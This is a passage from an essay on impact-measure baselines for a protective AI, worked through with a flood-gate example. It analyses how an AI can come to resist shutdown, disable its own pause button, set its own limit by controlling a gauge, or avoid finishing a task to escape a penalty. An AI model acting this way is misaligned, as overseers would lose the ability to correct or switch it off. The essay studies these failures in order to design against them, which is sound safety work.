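| 5 | 29% | 3.0 | 10 | 70.5 |
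| 10 | 10% | 4.0 | 10 | 90.3 |

Even a town with no defenses left would need only four and a half years. The later loss is 10 units no matter when the notice begins, so this baseline doesn't drift. During the notice, the AI also stops every flood in the baseline, so there is no predicted disaster to make other harm look small. Stopping the flood is therefore not a change from the baseline, and a penalty on every change no longer discourages it.

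However, designers have to specify how the AI protects the town during the notice. If they specify the slow, careful method, an AI that uses the quick one is penalized for all 50 units of harm it does. If even the careful method floods farmland worth 40 units, that damage is part of the baseline and carries no penalty. In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner similarly suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of inaction. Vika explained there that impact measures generally avoid specifying what should happen because doing so usually takes human input for each new environment. That input might be a page of instructions for a flood gate, but for an AI that guards against unknown epidemics, writing the instructions could be most of the work.

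An orderly withdrawal also suits a planned retirement better than an emergency. If people find a dangerous flaw in year 10, they may want the AI off that day rather than four years later. The town would then lose about 241 units over the next four years while it rebuilt, compared with none in the orderly-withdrawal baseline. Against the never-deployed baseline, the difference would be about 201 units, so assuming an orderly withdrawal makes the conflict over sudden shutdown slightly worse.

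The assumed rebuilding rate is probably generous, since relearning in Park and colleagues' model is slowest when people have the least skill left. If half of what the town loses each year can't be recovered, perhaps because the last people who could teach it have died, an orderly withdrawal after ten years leaves a yearly loss of about 50 units. If people can't relearn anything, the loss is 90.3 units, and this baseline drifts as far as the stepwise one. New pumps also wouldn't move the 900 families off the meadow.

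The length of the forecast also matters here. Naiff and Goel suggest a limited window as a middle ground. The AI chooses a plan for a fixed period, and the penalty compares the whole plan with inaction over that period. The AI then has a reason to clean up after itself within the window, but not to reverse old changes that people have built their lives around. For an orderly withdrawal, the window would have to be longer than the four years of rebuilding in this example. The penalty would not count damage that appears after the window closes.

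### Handing the decision to people

Another baseline assumes that people make the decision when the AI does not. Vanessa Kosoy works on a form of machine learning in which an algorithm occasionally delegates an action to an outside advisor (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2019). Kosoy later proposed judging an AI against one that always delegates to the human. Under this standard, an AI should not make things worse than they would be if people handled them on their own, as far as those people can tell. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* treats this as a close relative of its own baseline, the world with no agent deployed.

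This is a clear improvement for the car on the winding road. The car crashes if the AI does nothing, but if the AI delegates, the passenger takes the wheel. The coffee then stays in its cup in the baseline, so an AI that spills it incurs a penalty.

The improvement lasts only as long as people keep the skill to take over from the AI. Suppose that people can take over the flood gate, and that trained operators with the gate and the pumps would at first stop 95% of the damage. The baseline loss is then 5 units, half of what it would be without the gate. If their ability falls by 20% each year, the loss reaches 89.8 by year 10, almost the same as with an open gate. If they practice enough to lose only 5% a year, it reaches 43. Closing a gate may be so simple that nobody forgets how, and then the baseline would hardly drift. People could more easily lose the ability to judge whether a cluster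 of fevers is the start of an epidemic.

Because Kosoy's principle relies on people's own beliefs, it can also go wrong when they overestimate their abilities. The Turkish students who copied answers from a chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. A council that similarly failed to notice its loss of skill would think it could still manage the gate, so the limit on the AI would stay strict. But the council might also insist on taking over in a flood that it couldn't handle.

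Actually delegating some decisions to people would help more than only imagining it, because people would keep more of their skill. Required practice had this effect in Park and colleagues' simulations.

### Applying the stricter of two baselines

Designers who don't trust any single baseline could calculate the penalty under two baselines and apply the larger one. Suppose they combine stepwise inaction with the never-deployed baseline and count only losses. In year 10, closing the gate would flood farmland worth 40 units, and leaving it open would cost the town 90.3 units.

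| | Penalty with stepwise inaction | Penalty with the never-deployed baseline | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate open | 0 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Close the gate | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The AI closes the gate, because 30 is less than 80.3. The unpenalized harm also stays at 10 units every year, since the never-deployed baseline is always at least as strict when only losses count.

Combining the two baselines gives a different result if the penalty counts every change. In year 10, stopping the flood carries a penalty of 90.3, measured from the stepwise baseline, and doing nothing carries a penalty of 80.3, measured from the never-deployed baseline. Protecting the town also earns a reward of 20, so the AI is 10 units better off protecting it than doing nothing, the same margin as in year 0. With the never-deployed baseline alone, that margin would grow from 10 to 90.3, so combining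 the two removes much of the AI's growing reason to resist a shutdown.

But the AI now has a net score of −70.3 even when it does its job. If a shutdown also ended the penalties, the AI would score higher by getting itself switched off, and the town would lose its protector when it most needed one. If the penalties continued, the AI could raise its score by restoring the pumps, or by stopping the council from selling them.

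The combination fails more clearly when designers use it as a cap. Suppose they forbid any action that does more than 15 units of harm beyond either baseline. Closing the gate does 30 units more harm than the never-deployed baseline, and leaving the gate open does 80.3 more, so both are forbidden. The designers then need a fallback, and if they choose inaction, which seems natural for a low-impact AI, the town floods.

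### A cap that only people can raise

An absolute cap on harm doesn't need a baseline. Suppose the AI may do no more than 15 units of harm in a year, regardless of how much the river would have done, and only the council can raise the cap. The AI could then loosen the limit only by persuading the council.

The cap stays the same, but the town loses more over time by waiting for the council. When the river rises, the AI asks to flood 40 units' worth of farmland. The water takes two days to reach the town, and the council takes three to decide. In year 0, the town loses 10 units because of the delay, which is less than the farmland is worth. In year 10, it loses 90.3. A council that has been through this once will probably raise the cap permanently, and the extra 25 units will then be available even in years without a flood.

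The council could instead approve emergency powers in advance, such as permission to flood the lower fields when the river passes a certain height. The permission should end when the water falls. Somebody other than the AI should read the gauge, because an AI that controls the measurement can set its own limit. Advance approval works only for emergencies that people have thought of.

### If the AI stops halfway

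All these rules accept people's dependence and try to keep it from affecting the limit. Designers could also try to prevent the dependence.

Turner once proposed that a measure of impact should penalize any plan that would have a large impact if someone disabled the AI partway through. For instance, juggling bombs is dangerous even if the juggler is very good, because the bombs fall if the juggler stops. Turner no longer endorses grading impact measures by the list of requirements that included this one. Still, the idea fits a protective AI well, because disabling the AI could cause great harm even after ten years of flawless flood protection.

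Suppose designers require that the town lose no more than 15 units in a year if the AI stops. The plan to protect the town meets this requirement in year 0, when the loss would be 10 units. After one year the loss would be 28, so the plan fails unless it includes maintaining the pumps. The requirement would therefore force designers and the council to discuss the pumps while the town still had them. In year 10 the requirement can't help designers choose a plan, because every plan fails, including switching the AI off immediately. They would then have to rank the plans, perhaps by how quickly each brings the loss back down.

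*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) suggests building this into the AI's calculations by having it assume some chance, at every step, that it will stop working, even if the real chance is smaller. In the river town, if the AI suddenly failed in year 10, people would lose about 202 units more than they would have with their original defenses, spread over the years it takes to rebuild. An AI that assumes a 5% yearly chance of failure would count this as an expected loss of about 10 units a year, half its reward for stopping the flood. At 1%, the expected loss would be only about 2 units, so the effect depends heavily on a failure probability that designers have to invent.

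### Penalizing the loss of human ability

Heitzig and Potham's larger proposal is an AI whose whole objective is to increase people's power, which they define as the ability to attain many possible goals. For one person the measure is

I = log₂ (sum over goals of C²),

where C is the probability that the person attains a goal, discounted for delay. Someone who can reliably choose among eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. Squaring C means that a goal with an even chance of success counts only a quarter as much as a certain one. Unlike the best-known impact measures, this one tracks people's options and not the AI's.

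The measure does not detect dependence by itself, because it counts everything people can do with the AI's help. If the town can attain eight outcomes with the AI and two without it, the measure gives the town 3 bits as long as the AI expects to keep working. The assumed chance of failure is meant to correct this.

Without that correction, dependence also affects whether people can pause the AI. Heitzig and Potham analyze an AI that can enable or disable its own pause button. When people have a lot of power either way, the AI leaves the button working roughly as long as

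p · γ · d < 1.

Here p is the chance that people will press the button when they can, γ is how much the AI values the next step compared with the present one, and d is how many bits of power people gain from its help. If γ is 0.99 and d is 10, the AI accepts a p of up to about 10%. If d doubles, it accepts only about 5%. The more people rely on the AI, the less willing it is to let them pause it, and in most cases it also disables a second button that would destroy it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, also lists refusing a pause as a possible result. It leaves open whether this is undesirable, since the AI refuses only when that increases human power by its own measure.

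Designers could use human power as a limit instead of a goal. One version forbids the AI to let long-term human power fall below its starting level. That limit can't drift, but Heitzig and Potham warn that the AI might find no action that satisfies it. In an appendix, they suggest comparing future power with people's present level instead. This limit drifts because it falls whenever human power does, which also makes it easier to satisfy after a decline.

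Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use a fixed floor inside the reward. When the AI finishes its task, they add a term based on how well others can do from then on. One version of this term is the average, over everything others might value, of

min(V(s′), V(s₀)),

where V(s₀) is how well others could have done from the starting state and V(s′) is how well they can do from the final one. Suppose V is the damage that the town can prevent without the AI. It was 90 at the start and is 9.7 in year 10, so the AI's score is 80.3 lower than if the town had kept its pumps. If the AI helped the town reach 95, the term would still be 90. The AI therefore has a reason to preserve what people can do, but none to stop them from getting better at it or from building a school.

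This is close to what a protective AI needs, but three features of the method cause trouble.

- The term arrives only when the AI finishes, so an AI that has weakened people can avoid the bad score by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the AI will finish if every step before then costs it something. An AI that earns 20 units a year for flood protection is in the opposite position.
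- Other people in the model have fixed behavior, so they never forget anything. A variant rewards the AI for leaving the world in a state where others can still use their skills. It would protect the pumps, but it would not register that the crew no longer knew how to run them.
- If V covers people's welfare as a whole, the AI can make up for a harm by doing enough good elsewhere, as the paper acknowledges. A richer town could then count as no worse off even though it was helpless against the river.

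Nayebi's ranked goals put deference to people and access to the off switch first, so no amount of predicted flood damage justifies resisting a shutdown. But the proof that people also benefit assumes that an immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero. If zero means the town as it would have been without the AI, the assumption holds in year 0, but by year 10 a shutdown is worth −80.3 in its first year. The AI would still obey, but the proof would no longer guarantee that people benefit.

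### Drills and fallbacks

Any penalty for lost ability requires someone to measure that ability. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for personal AI assistants, subtracts a term for harmful dependence from the AI's score and adds one for lasting gains in the user's skill. It also recommends periodically testing critical abilities without the AI's help, because good results with the AI can hide a decline. For the river town, this test is a drill in which the crew runs the pumps while the gate is out of action, and someone other than the AI should grade it.

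*Brainrot* (2026) proposes stronger measures for people who rely too much on chatbots, from suggestions to take a break to enforced time quotas. A quota could work for small floods, where the AI might leave one in five to the pump crew, but it makes no sense for a catastrophe that happens once. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organizations, includes measures that fit better, such as requiring people to take part in high-impact decisions and reassessing how much they rely on a system as it grows.

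Drills also need equipment that works when the AI doesn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI but no workable alternative to it. Independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures would make switching it off less disruptive. The paper stresses that a fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. Electric pumps are a poor fallback if the same AI runs the power grid, and so is a second AI with the same flaw as the first.

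### Permission that runs out

An expiry date would force the town to decide regularly whether it still wants the AI, but the interval has to be short. After two years, the town could rebuild its defenses in about a year and a half, so the council could realistically decide against renewal. After ten years, rebuilding would take four years, and Goertzel's planned handover after 200 years would come far too late.

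The date alone may do little, because a council facing a loss of 90.3 units will renew almost anything. It would matter more if renewal depended on the result of a drill. For example, the council could renew the permission for two years only if the crew shows that it can stop at least 60% of a flood without the AI. If the crew fails, the orderly withdrawal should begin, with the AI still working while people rebuild, because switching it off at once would punish the town for being unprepared. A missed deadline should also start the withdrawal, since neither indefinite renewal nor a sudden stop is a good default.

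### What is an unused pump worth?

The council had a sensible reason for selling the pumps, since maintaining unused equipment costs money. Suppose that a full rebuilding effort costs 10 units a year and restores 20 percentage points of protection, and that people's defenses otherwise still decline by a fifth each year. Keeping defenses at 90% means restoring 18 points a year, which costs 9 units, while keeping them at 60% means restoring 12 points, which costs 6.

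| Defenses in year 10 | Yearly cost of upkeep | Extra loss if the AI suddenly fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no upkeep) | 0 | 202 |
| 60% | 6 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 |

On these invented figures, keeping 60% pays for itself if the AI's chance of failing each year is above about 3.7%. Going from 60% to 90% costs less but also saves much less, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 7.5%. If the AI fails once a century, or about a 1% chance each year, the town would save money on average by selling its pumps.

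But that calculation leaves out the effect on the AI's limit. From year 3 on, the AI with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on losses alone uses the quick method, which does 50 units of harm a year, to gain 1 extra unit of reward. If people keep their defenses at 60%, the loss from doing nothing never exceeds 40 units, so the quick method always carries a penalty of at least 10 and the AI never uses it. Each year, the town spends 6 units and avoids 50 units of harm, even if the AI never fails. Defenses are useful every year in this way when the AI's limit depends on what people could do without it.

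### Threats that people could never stop

People may be unable to maintain any defense against some threats, such as a large asteroid with little warning or an attack by a much more capable AI. Drills don't help with these threats, because people never had an ability to preserve. If people's own defenses would stop none of the damage, the loss without the AI is 100 units in both year 0 and year 10. The baseline doesn't drift, but the limit is extremely loose from the first day. The never-deployed baseline doesn't help either, because people would have been just as helpless if the AI had never been deployed. An absolute cap still works, and so does a baseline that specifies how the AI should carry out the rescue.

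Even then, people can maintain abilities other than stopping the threat. They can store food and plan evacuations, which might cut the damage from 100 units to 80. They can also run their own telescopes, so they don't have to rely on the AI's warning that an asteroid is coming. If the same AI guards against ordinary floods, designers should score the two threats separately. Otherwise the asteroid would let the AI cause up to 100 units of harm without penalty while closing a flood gate, however well the town maintained its pumps.
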